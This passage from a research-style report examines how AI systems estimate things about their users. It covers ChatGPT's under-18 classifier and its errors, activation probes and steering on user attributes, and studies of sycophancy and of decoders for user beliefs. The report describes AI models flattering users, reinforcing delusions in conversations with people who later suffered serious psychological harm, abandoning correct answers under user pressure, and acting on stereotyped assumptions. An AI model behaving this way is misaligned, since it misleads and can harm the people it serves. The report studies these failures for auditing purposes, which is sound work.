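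X's formula could use both kinds of evidence. A platform can train a model to predict how a user would answer a survey question about a post, then add that probability to the weighted sum. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms already do this and that it can help keep users. The new term's effect on each score would be easy to calculate, but someone would still have to decide how many predicted replies a predicted "yes" is worth.

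## The user's age: ChatGPT's classifier and probes inside a chat model

X's code contains a step that guesses each user's gender, with no clear effect on the feed. ChatGPT similarly estimates whether a user is under 18, and OpenAI uses the result to decide what the chatbot will discuss. A chat model may also form an implicit estimate of a user's age, which researchers have tried to read from the model's activations. Age is useful for comparing explicit and implicit estimates because, unlike a wish for comfort, it has a definite right answer.

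### How ChatGPT sorts its users

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and usage patterns over time to estimate whether the account probably belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about to this list. Neither document gives the weight of each signal or the probability at which an account counts as under 18.

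For users it classifies as under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. It also restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play. OpenAI applies these protections by default when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI made the same estimate affect more of ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users who give an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, are automatically placed in a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. There the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If a user seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, it can redirect them to Study Mode, which asks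 guiding questions instead of giving answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI expected to complete the global launch within two weeks. Before the change, an adult misjudged as under 18 might have noticed only that some subjects were off limits, but an adult student may now also have trouble getting direct answers to homework questions.

When a new prediction moves an account into the teen version, the user receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT. The account settings show the age category, but the user can't edit it there. An adult can contest it through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, sometimes both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the protections and stops predicting that account's age. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an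 age prediction. A user who appeals with a selfie therefore gets a second estimate, based on their face. The process can correct the category, but it doesn't explain the classifier's prediction.

### How many adults a small error rate affects

OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement and help page that the system makes mistakes, but doesn't give error rates. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system was at one point misjudging about 12% of underage users as adults. Sherwood News attributes this figure to the age estimation feature, so it does not describe Persona's checks. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, and 12% would be 12 million, though the rate matters less for those who gave their real age. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performs to industry standards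 and that no such system is foolproof.

No one has published how often the system makes the opposite error and takes an adult for a minor, but complaints show that it happens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults placed in the teen version, including paying subscribers. Some objected to sending a selfie, and one threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one.

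Even a low rate would affect many people, because most users are adults. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 users are adults and 100 are minors, and that the classifier catches 88 of the minors, in line with the reported 12% error. If f is the share of adults it misjudges, then

adults' share of restricted users = 900·f / (900·f + 88)

The table uses invented values of f.

| Share of adults misjudged (f) | Adults restricted | Minors restricted | Adults' share of restricted users |
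|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 9% |
| 5% | 45 | 88 | 34% |
| 10% | 90 | 88 | 51% |

If the classifier mistakes 5% of adults for minors, a third of the people it restricts are adults. Among a billion users, it would wrongly restrict 45 million adults.

The classifier's own decisions could be less reliable than this, because some minors state their age and don't need to be classified. If 60 of the 100 minors do so, the classifier would catch about 35 of the other 40 while still restricting 45 adults, so most of its restrictions would be wrong.

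With its safer default, OpenAI acts on weaker evidence that a user is a minor, so it misses fewer minors but restricts more adults. This is reasonable if a mistake harms an adult little and a child a lot, although the burden on an adult includes giving a selfie or an ID to a company they may never have heard of.

Appeals can correct only some of these errors, because a 15-year-old in the adult version, unlike an adult in the teen version, usually has no reason to verify their age. Only the account holder can complete the check, so OpenAI tells parents whose child's account has wrongly moved to the adult version to talk to the child. Records of successful appeals would therefore include many misjudged adults and hardly any missed minors. To measure both kinds of error, an auditor would need a sample of users whose ages are known from another source.

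### Reading age from the activations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues at Harvard and Google looked for implicit estimates of this kind inside the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B. They trained linear probes to read the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Together, such estimates form a user model, which is a system's picture of the person it is dealing with.

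Training the probes required conversations in which the user's attributes were known. The researchers found no suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations while role-playing users with a given attribute. To check the labels, they asked GPT-4 to guess the attribute from each conversation. Its guess matched the label in 88% of the conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. Most mismatches on age were between neighbouring groups, such as children under 13 and adolescents aged 13 to 17.

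Chen and colleagues then trained two kinds of probe. They trained the reading probes on activations at the last token of an appended sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is". They trained the control probes, which they intended for steering, on activations at the end of the user's last message. The accuracies below are for conversations left out of training.

| Attribute | Reading probe, accuracy | Control probe, accuracy | Reading probe, steering success | Control probe, steering success |
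|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The steering test used 30 questions per attribute, chosen because their answers might depend on that attribute. For gender, one question was how to style one's hair for a formal event. The researchers had Llama answer each question twice, steering it towards opposite groups, such as adolescents and older adults. GPT-4 then judged which answer suited which group, so guessing would be right half the time. The control probes steered better than the reading probes, although they predicted the attributes slightly less accurately. The direction that best predicts an attribute is evidently not always the best one for changing the output.

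Steering sometimes changed the content of the model's answers as well as their tone. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its estimate of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

### Showing the estimate to the user

Chen and colleagues used the probes in a dashboard called TalkTuner, which shows the top guess for each attribute beside the chat, with a confidence from 0 to 100%. A user can pin an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100%, and the system then steers the model accordingly and writes a new answer.

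Nineteen people tried it while asking for an outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They strongly wanted to see the readings (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0), although five said seeing the inferences was uncomfortable. The controls also helped them discover biases. When a man planning ten days in the Maldives moved his socioeconomic status towards "low", the new itinerary lasted only eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

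The readings were less accurate for these people than for the synthetic users. After six turns, they were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Labelling every participant a college-educated adult woman would have averaged at least 82%, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were in the 18-to-64 age group, and 11 were women. The readings were also right more often for men (70.4% over all turns) than for women (58.6%).

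But an auditor of a chat model needs the probe to match the model's estimate of the user, even when that estimate is wrong, whereas a system that restricts minors needs an estimate that matches the user's real age. One man found that the dashboard had him down as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The reading was wrong about him but seems to have matched the model's estimate, and Chen and colleagues saw this happen several times. If a model's estimates were poor, even a perfect probe would score badly against users' real attributes.

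### The same accuracy from the words alone

In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) analysed the synthetic conversations and cast doubt on what the high accuracies meant. Garg trained simple classifiers on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short runs of letters in the text, without using Llama's activations or any other language model.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Wording only | Wording only, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's |
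|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe fell within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control probe scored slightly below the classifier. The classifiers did about as well with only the user's side of the conversation. This makes sense because the role-playing models were instructed to make the attribute show. An imaginary child might mention a teacher and a bedtime, and a probe could reach 0.98 just because the activations still carry traces of those words.

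Garg also concludes that the classifiers rely partly on the writing style of the model that produced the conversation, since their accuracy fell when they moved from GPT-3.5's conversations to Llama's. That is plausible for age and socioeconomic status, where classifiers trained on Llama's own conversations did better (0.93 and 0.97), but doubtful for gender, where they reached only 0.77. Llama's conversations may have revealed less about gender.

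The result undermines the step from "a probe can predict the user's age" to "the model has worked out the user's age". Chen and colleagues also argued that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. But the reading probes use the last token of a sentence that is the same in every conversation about a given attribute, so before the first layer, the activations at that token contain nothing about the user. Accuracy therefore has to start near chance and rise as the network brings in information from earlier tokens, whether that information is an inference about age or a trace of the word "bedtime".

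Garg does not conclude that the model lacks a user model, because this test can't settle the question. When the words alone give 0.98, a probe has almost no room to show that the model has added anything. Garg cites other probes, trained to separate true statements from false ones, that passed a harder test. After training on comparisons between numbers, they were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier with the same training was at chance. A convincing test for age would likewise need conversations in which the words that helped during training no longer help.

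This criticism doesn't undermine the steering results. A classifier based on wording can predict a user's age, but that doesn't explain why steering changes Llama's answers. Something in the steering direction affects the age of reader the answers seem to suit.

It is less clear that the direction represents age. It might represent school and slang, and GPT-4 would still match the resulting answers to an adolescent. The experiment also doesn't show that the model makes a similar adjustment when a real teenager writes to it, because the researchers pushed the model along this direction themselves.

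### Stereotypes against stated identity

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. The study built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through the open models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user either stated a group at the start, as in "Hello I am a 16-year-old", or gave no such information. The user then asked for advice over six rounds, about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group.

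The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, including a class for "no information". This avoids most of Garg's objection because the introductions contain no foods or hobbies. A classifier trained on the wording of the same introductions would have had little evidence to use when a user mentioned miso soup. If the probe then outputs "Asian", the activations must connect the soup with the group.

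After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, Gemma's probe read "Asian" 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. The effect was smaller in Llama, where the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, so an auditor who relied on those answers would have missed the assumption. Indirect requests sometimes exposed it. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

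Stating one's identity helped the probes classify users correctly, but not always. When users stated one gender and then discussed interests stereotypical of another, Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes had a stronger effect on Gemma. For some combinations of groups, such as white users with stereotypically Hispanic interests, its probe predicted the group that matched the stereotype more often than the one the user had stated.

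The probes also offered a partial remedy, since an operator could apparently use them to replace one assumption about the user with another, though not to stop the model from making any. Steering towards the stated group made it the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations, and more of the answers mentioned it. Steering towards "no information" generally failed, and answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

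The age readings need particular caution because, as neutral conversations went on, the probes on Llama and Gemma tended to classify the user as a child, although the user had said nothing about age. A tool that acted on those readings without checking them would restrict adults who asked about neutral topics such as bread and water.

### What real conversations give away

Models seem to learn much less about users from ordinary conversations than from ones full of stereotypes. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used 34,532 real conversations with participants who had reported their age, gender and other attributes. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to infer seven attributes from single conversations in one of their two datasets. It scored 50.5 out of 100 on age, while always guessing the most common age group would have scored 52.8.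 It beat that strategy only on gender and English proficiency.

Probes did better than guessing in the later layers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not by much. When the researchers reduced each attribute to two equally common groups, the best scores were around 0.70, far below the 0.98 on synthetic conversations. The lower scores are a better guide to what an auditor should expect from a probe on real users. Still, the participants were paid crowdworkers, some of whom started from an assigned opening message, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversations would have more evidence about its users.

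The researchers also examined whether such estimates affect advice by adding an unrelated question to the end of each conversation, such as what starting salary to ask for in a described job, and comparing the answers. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the average gap between the two most different groups was only $342, but individual conversations could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000.

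The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's attributes did. Users who discussed luxury travel got higher recommendations, and those who mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. Younger participants discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why their recommendations were slightly lower on average. Because the topic is partly a proxy for age, the model can treat young people differently without estimating that they are young.

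For Gemma, the researchers separated the two influences. The table shows the average difference between the salaries recommended to two users.

| | Same demographic group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194, and changing the group adds at most $25. Most of the variation remains even when the topic and group are both the same, perhaps because the researchers sorted these conversations into only about two dozen broad topics. Their other dataset has finer categories, and there a statistical model accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice, with topics as the strongest predictors.

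This limits what a control like TalkTuner's could achieve. Suppose a 22-year-old asks about job hunting and then about salary. Setting their age to 45 might remove the effect of the model's age estimate, but the job hunt is still in the conversation and may lower the salary the model suggests anyway. In the sum at the start of the report, the topic is a side path. Telling the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user didn't reliably prevent this either, as it worked only for political questions.

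### Two estimates of the same user

ChatGPT's replies can reflect a user's stated age of 13 while the account stays in the adult category. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes an experiment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Over a week, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning the start of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot remarked on how people develop "at 13", but the accounts remained in the adult category. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports the same result from repeated tests over many days.

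The model that wrote the replies had clearly used the age the testers gave, but the classifier that controls the protections either had not received it or had not acted on it. The test can't show how often the classifier misses real teenagers, because the testers were presumably adults and may have used ChatGPT at hours typical of adults. But the result fits poorly with OpenAI's promise of a safer default when it has incomplete information, as it would seem to have about a days-old account whose user keeps claiming to be 13.

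The table compares the two forms on the four questions an audit must answer.

| Question | ChatGPT's age classifier | Probe on a chat model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Can an auditor read the estimate? | OpenAI can; users see only a category | Only with access to the activations |
| Does it measure what its name says? | Testable against known ages, but OpenAI has published no such test | Doubtful, since probes may respond to topic or wording |
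| Does it affect the output? | Yes, by design | Steering does, but ordinary use is less certain |
| Is it the only route? | No, the chat model also reads the conversation | No, topics can change advice directly |

The explicit estimate has the clearer advantage when auditors want to know how an estimate is used, because OpenAI's own rules connect the age category to the protections. The evidence on how well those protections work is mixed. Fowler reports that ChatGPT refused sexual role play on accounts registered to teenagers. But the share of prompts that got a hotline in reply, among those that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, fell from 33% before the August launch to 23% after it. That comparison covers everything OpenAI changed in between, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the age category. A cleaner test would send identical prompts from two accounts that differ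 only in that category.

The chat model can also form its own estimate of a user's age, separate from the classifier's. When a 40-year-old verifies her age with Persona, OpenAI stops predicting it, but the chat model still receives her messages. If she asks for help with algebra and mentions a boy band, it might address her as a teenager, much as Gemma's activations sometimes reflected a user's hobbies rather than their stated gender. Outsiders can't probe ChatGPT's activations for this estimate, but they could verify an account as an adult's, ask the same question after conversations with youthful and middle-aged cues, and compare the answers.

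## What the user wants: assumptions behind flattering answers

Besides estimating a user's age, a chatbot may estimate whether the user wants comfort or criticism. If it guesses wrongly, it may become sycophantic, agreeing with users or affirming them more than the situation warrants. Cheng and colleagues proposed that language models are sycophantic because they overestimate how often users want reassurance. They tested this with the stated scores, probes and steering described at the start of the report.

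They focused on social sycophancy, which concerns personal matters, and had a language model score three forms of it from 1 to 5. Validation is emotional affirmation, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Indirectness is hedged advice, such as "you might want to try". Framing is accepting a question's premise when the premise should be challenged.

### One message and nine scores

In the message at the start of the report, the user's boyfriend has deleted every photo of them. In one of their prompts, the researchers ask the model for its top three "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, and then for a reply. For this message, GPT-4o thought it most likely that the user distrusted their partner, with a probability of 0.5. Its other two mental models were that the user was overthinking and that they were looking for a rational explanation, such as an accident.

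The researchers used two more prompts to get scores on nine fixed dimensions. They took five from a psychological classification of social support and added four that they suspected were linked to sycophancy.

| What GPT-4o was asked to score | Score | Expected effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| User wants emotional support | 0.85 | More |
| User wants validation | 0.8 | More |
| User knows more about the situation than the model | 0.7 | More |
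| User is right | 0.6 | More |
| User wants to belong to a group | 0.4 | More |
| User wants company | 0.2 | More |
| User wants information and guidance | 0.7 | Less |
| User wants objectivity | 0.5 | Less |
| User wants practical help | 0.1 | Less |

Three people scored a sample of 90 messages on the same dimensions. GPT-4o's scores, measured against their labels, had an AUROC of 0.90 for emotional support but only 0.62 for objectivity. The three people were also guessing, since they hadn't written the messages.

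The scores might help with monitoring long conversations. Cheng and colleagues applied them to eight transcripts from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm after a chatbot reinforced their delusions. When GPT-4o and Gemini did the scoring, the assumptions expected to increase sycophancy grew stronger as the conversations went on. When Llama 3.3 70B scored the same transcripts, those assumptions grew weaker, possibly because that model handles long texts poorly. Monitoring based on these scores would therefore depend heavily on which model produces them.

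### Asking can change the reply

The stated assumptions predicted the replies. The score for emotional support correlated with the amount of validation in the reply at 0.62, and the score for "user is right" correlated with accepting the user's framing at 0.47.

But the model wrote its scores immediately before its reply, so the scores were part of the text it was continuing and could make the reply more flattering. The replies used to calculate the correlations may therefore depend on the assumptions more than ordinary replies do. In simulated 20-turn conversations, several assumptions grew stronger over time, and they grew faster when the researchers left all the earlier assumptions in the conversation history.

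An auditor can avoid influencing the user's reply by putting the question to a separate copy of the conversation. Cheng and colleagues tried this in their simulations and found similar trends in the assumptions. But the question may still alter the state that the auditor wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small and medium-sized models rate their own "happiness" and three similar states from 0 to 9, and used linear probes to track the same states in the activations. Asking for a rating moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far.

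The ratings were more closely related to the model's state after the question than before it. Where a probe and a rating were significantly related, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in the rating when Martorell and Bianchi read it after the question, and 2.0% when they read it before. Both concerned the model's supposed moods rather than its assumptions about a user, but the ratings changed little when the question was about the user instead. An auditor with access to the activations should probably read them before asking the model anything.

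Further training can also remove the correlation between a model's stated assumption and flattery. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about chatbot users, then gave each copy 300 requests for advice using Cheng and colleagues' prompts. In the original model, the score for wanting validation correlated at 0.31 with validation in the reply. In a copy trained on documents that described users as mostly exploiting other people, the correlation was −0.02. This copy was more inclined to assume that users wanted validation, yet its replies were the least sycophantic of all.

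### From scores to a direction

To study the assumptions without asking for them, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the stated scores. They ran each message through Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens. They trained 63 probes because they used scores from several models for each dimension. The mean R² was 0.64 on the 70B model and 0.50 on the 8B model. Emotional support was the easiest to predict, with an R² of 0.91 on the 70B model and 0.77 on the 8B model.

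Those figures partly reflect the mixture of messages. The average score for emotional support was between 0.63 and 0.73 on the three sets of personal questions and about 0.05 on trivia questions, so a probe that could only tell relationship trouble from trivia would do well. The researchers therefore also tested how well the probes separated high scores (above 0.7) from low ones (below 0.3) within each set of messages. The average AUROC was 0.81 to 0.85 on the 70B model and 0.72 to 0.81 on the 8B model. These results are still good, but leaving out the middling scores made the task easier, and a classifier given only the wording might do as well, as one did for age.

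In another test, the researchers added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the same sentence with "not" in it to 300 messages, and did the same for the other dimensions. All but two of the probes scored the positive version significantly higher. The two versions share nearly all their words, so the probes must respond to more than a mention of support.

### Steering the reply

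Cheng and colleagues then used the probes to steer the model, replacing the activations h with h + α·v as described earlier. A positive α along the emotional-support direction should make the reply about the deleted photos more soothing, and a negative α should make it less so.

The researchers varied α from −4 to 4 and measured how consistently sycophancy rose or fell with it. The table gives rank correlations for the 70B model. Each cell holds three values, for probes trained on the scores stated by GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 70B. Values between −0.79 and 0.79 are not statistically significant.

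| Steering towards | Validation | Indirectness | Accepting the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, −0.68, −0.32 |
| Wants to belong | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 | 1.00, −0.96, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.20, 0.86 |
| Wants information and guidance | −0.96, −0.79, −1.00 | 1.00, 0.89, −0.43 | −0.89, −0.96, −0.99 |
| Wants objectivity | −0.75, −0.68, −0.75 | 0.89, 0.96, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.43, −0.75 |

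A correlation of 1.00 means that the average score rose with every increase in α, but it doesn't measure by how much. Cheng and colleagues describe the overall effect on framing as small. The validation results are the most convincing, because steering towards emotional support increased validation whichever model supplied the scores.

The results for belonging are more troubling. All three probes had the same name and read the same model's activations, but steering along two of them made replies more indirect, while steering along the third made them more direct. A dimension's name is evidently not enough to predict how steering along it will change the replies.

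Cheng and colleagues also checked whether steering changed the assumptions that the models stated. These assumptions shifted as expected for 17 of the 27 probes on the 70B model, but for only 15 of the 36 on the 8B model. The success rate should have been higher if each steering direction represented the assumption that the model stated.

Steering along the assumptions had a practical advantage over steering directly against sycophancy: it lowered the quality of the replies less for a comparable reduction in sycophancy. To make the comparison, the researchers trained probes to predict sycophancy itself and used them to steer against it. They measured quality with a reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers. Within the range of strengths in the table, steering along the assumptions lowered quality by about 10% at worst, while steering directly against sycophancy lowered it by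 more than 50% at worst.

Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions mediate sycophancy, meaning that the message affects the reply through the assumptions. The result fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the direct probes were also somewhat less accurate, and a poorly fitted direction could damage the replies for unrelated reasons. The researchers don't claim to have established a unique internal assumption.

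### Objectivity made the replies more evasive

Steering the models towards assuming that the user wanted objectivity made their replies more indirect, significantly so for six of the seven probes across the two models. The researchers had instead expected this assumption to make the models less sycophantic. They suggest that a less objective model is more opinionated and therefore more direct.

This is plausible because the judge measured indirectness by giving high scores to suggestions and low scores to imperatives such as "you have to stop spending money on unnecessary things". A reply that fairly sets out several explanations for the deleted photos would count as indirect even if it contained no flattery. If so, the direction may well be named correctly, and the mistake is treating hedged advice as a form of sycophancy.

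But the same direction also did harm that is hard to excuse as hedging. It made models more likely to give up a correct answer to a trivia question when the user suggested a wrong one, and less likely to correct false beliefs about cancer. An operator who turned up "wants objectivity" to get franker answers could therefore get worse ones. Cheng and colleagues had expected objectivity to reduce sycophancy, but they dropped it from that group of assumptions before calculating the group's combined results. They disclose this, but the exclusion makes the combined results look more consistent with their original predictions than they were.

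### Weak results on facts

Apart from objectivity, most of the directions had no significant effect on trivia questions, and the effects on the cancer questions were small. Cheng and colleagues suggest that changing an assumption about the user cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. This explanation makes sense for the cancer questions, which require specialist corrections. It is less convincing for trivia, where the measure is how much accuracy drops when the user suggests a wrong answer. A model can only lose points on questions it would otherwise get right. The researchers also mention some errors in their automatic marking of the trivia answers.

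Factual and social sycophancy may work differently. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which Baez and colleagues separated sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions by testing whether the probes and steering directions for one worked on the other.

Giving way to a user can also be reasonable, because the user's opinion is some evidence about the answer. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate this reasonable updating from flattery by asking a model for a probability in different conditions, including one where an unnamed person predicts an outcome and one where the user makes the same prediction. In an invented example, if the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after the stranger's prediction but to 0.80 after the user's, the extra 0.10 looks like flattery. The researchers found such extra shifts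 in several models. An assumption that the user wants agreement could explain the extra shift but not the rest, so steering against that assumption should leave much of the change in place.

### What people expect from a machine

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models get their assumptions from conversations between people, which make up much of their training text. To test whether people want different things from an AI, they showed two groups of crowdworkers the same questions. One group said what kind of support the asker was mainly seeking, while the other imagined putting the question to an AI and said what kind they would mainly expect.

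One set of questions invited reassurance, such as "Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying." In the human condition, 94% of answers named emotional or esteem support, which includes validation and encouragement, compared with 58% in the AI condition. On posts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' average score for "wants validation" was above 0.72 on both sets.

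Part of the gap may come from the wording, because people don't always expect to get what they are seeking. Someone might want sympathy from a chatbot but expect a list of tips. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided this problem by asking all 228 participants the same question. Participants described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. The gap seems to be real, since people wanted far more emotional support (by 0.77 standard deviations) and esteem support (by 0.64) from the person than from the AI, and about equal amounts of information from both.

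Even in the AI condition, 58% is still a majority, so a chatbot that assumed people wanted support on those questions would be right more often than not. People's choices also conflict with their stated expectations. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, often because it seemed to understand them best. That choice may not have been good for them. In a three-week experiment, people assigned to the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

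What users expect, what they choose and what benefits them can differ, just as someone who replies to a post on X may not have wanted to see it. An auditor checking a "wants comfort" estimate must therefore decide what would make it correct.

### Decoders that answer questions about the user

An auditor can avoid this problem by checking the estimate against the model's behaviour instead of the user. Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce did this in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They define a revealed belief as the assumption about the user that a model's replies imply. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks about the dollar exchange rate, a reply that gives the rate against the euro implies that the user lives in Europe.

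Choi and colleagues used revealed beliefs to train a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. They began by giving Llama 3.1 hints about 80 attributes. In one example, the hint was that the user exercised a few times a month, and the user then asked how many calories to eat. Another model judged whether each reply reflected the hint, and the researchers kept only the examples where it did. This left 78,964 for the 8B version of Llama and 109,514 for the 70B version.

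The decoder starts as a copy of the model it will study. It receives the activations from the user's question, but not those from the hint, along with a query such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" Training rewards it for answers that match the model's behaviour. Unlike a probe, it can also answer questions about attributes absent from its training data.

Choi and colleagues used real conversations with people who had reported their gender to test decoders that had not been trained on gender. On the 8B model, the decoder named the reported gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The more important comparison for an auditor is with the model's revealed belief, which the decoder matched 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' real genders.

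On the 70B model, the decoder identified the reported gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% when the model was asked an open question and 6% when it was asked a multiple-choice one. The researchers infer that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. But 47% is poor for an attribute with two common values, and direct questions may have scored low partly because the model avoids guessing someone's gender. For most other attributes, asking the 8B model directly often worked well.

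Revealed beliefs can also depend on the question. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. Asking for a Wikipedia-style summary box or an obituary avoided such a strong gender bias on the 8B model, but they found no request that did so for the 70B model or for the other attributes they tried.

### Testing the decoders by editing the model

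To test whether a decoder had found something the model used, Choi and colleagues adjusted the model's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female". They then ran the model with the altered activations. The model's behaviour usually changed to match when the decoder read every layer, but changed much less when it read only a middle layer, even though the two decoders were about equally accurate at reading users' attributes. An auditor who chooses a decoder by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that is of little use for correcting the model.

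The researchers also edited the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons influenced the model's answers and found 14 linked to France, 26 linked to India and 8 linked to South Korea. In one example, they strengthened the France neurons while the model processed a message from a user who eats kimchi stew every morning, and asked for a summary box about the user. As they increased the strength, the model became more likely to put France as the country, and the decoder's reading also shifted towards France. Neither kind of decoder was trained on such edits, but the readings from both tracked the edits well.

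These edits partly answer a serious objection, that the decoder might draw its own conclusion about the user instead of reporting the first model's. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested decoders of the same general type on factual questions, such as the currency of a country named in the text. The decoder averaged 64% on Llama 3.1 8B, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. A decoder might likewise recover the word "kimchi" from the activations and base its own conclusion on that. That can't explain the France experiment, because the message stayed the same while the decoder's answer changed. But the experiment used invented users with stereotypical habits, and the decoder could have detected the strengthened neurons directly, so it doesn't establish how the decoder reads an ordinary conversation.

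*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that decoders may also leave out information or add plausible details that the activations don't support. An auditor should treat a decoder's answer as another stated estimate, in this case about another model.

Transluce mainly tested attributes such as gender and country, and the method would be harder to apply to an assumption that the user wants comfort. A question about renewing a driving licence can reveal which nationality a model has assumed, and it is separate from the behaviour being investigated. If a comforting reply is the only evidence that the model assumed the user wants comfort, using that assumption to explain the reply is circular. An auditor would need another request whose answer depends on the same assumption, such as asking the model to recommend either a sympathetic book or a blunt one.

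## Confidence: what a language model says and what it acts on

A model's confidence in its own answers is one of the easier intermediate estimates to audit, because anyone with an answer key can check whether the answers are right. By contrast, only the user can confirm a model's estimate of whether they wanted comfort. Auditing confidence is still difficult because several quantities could be called the model's confidence, and they often differ.

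One question in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, and option 2 is correct. Suppose a model answers "2". An auditor could take three readings, here with invented values. The model gave the token "2" a probability of 0.99 before choosing it. When asked how likely its answer is to be correct, it outputs "Likely", which the prompt defines as 0.6 to 0.7. A linear probe on its activations, trained on other answers marked right or wrong, gives 0.4.

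The output probability is used to choose the next token, so an auditor has to check whether it also measures the chance that the answer is right. It looks most like an explicit estimate because it has a fixed place in the system. The label "Likely" is a stated estimate, and the probe is an attempt to read an implicit one.

### Calibration and ranking

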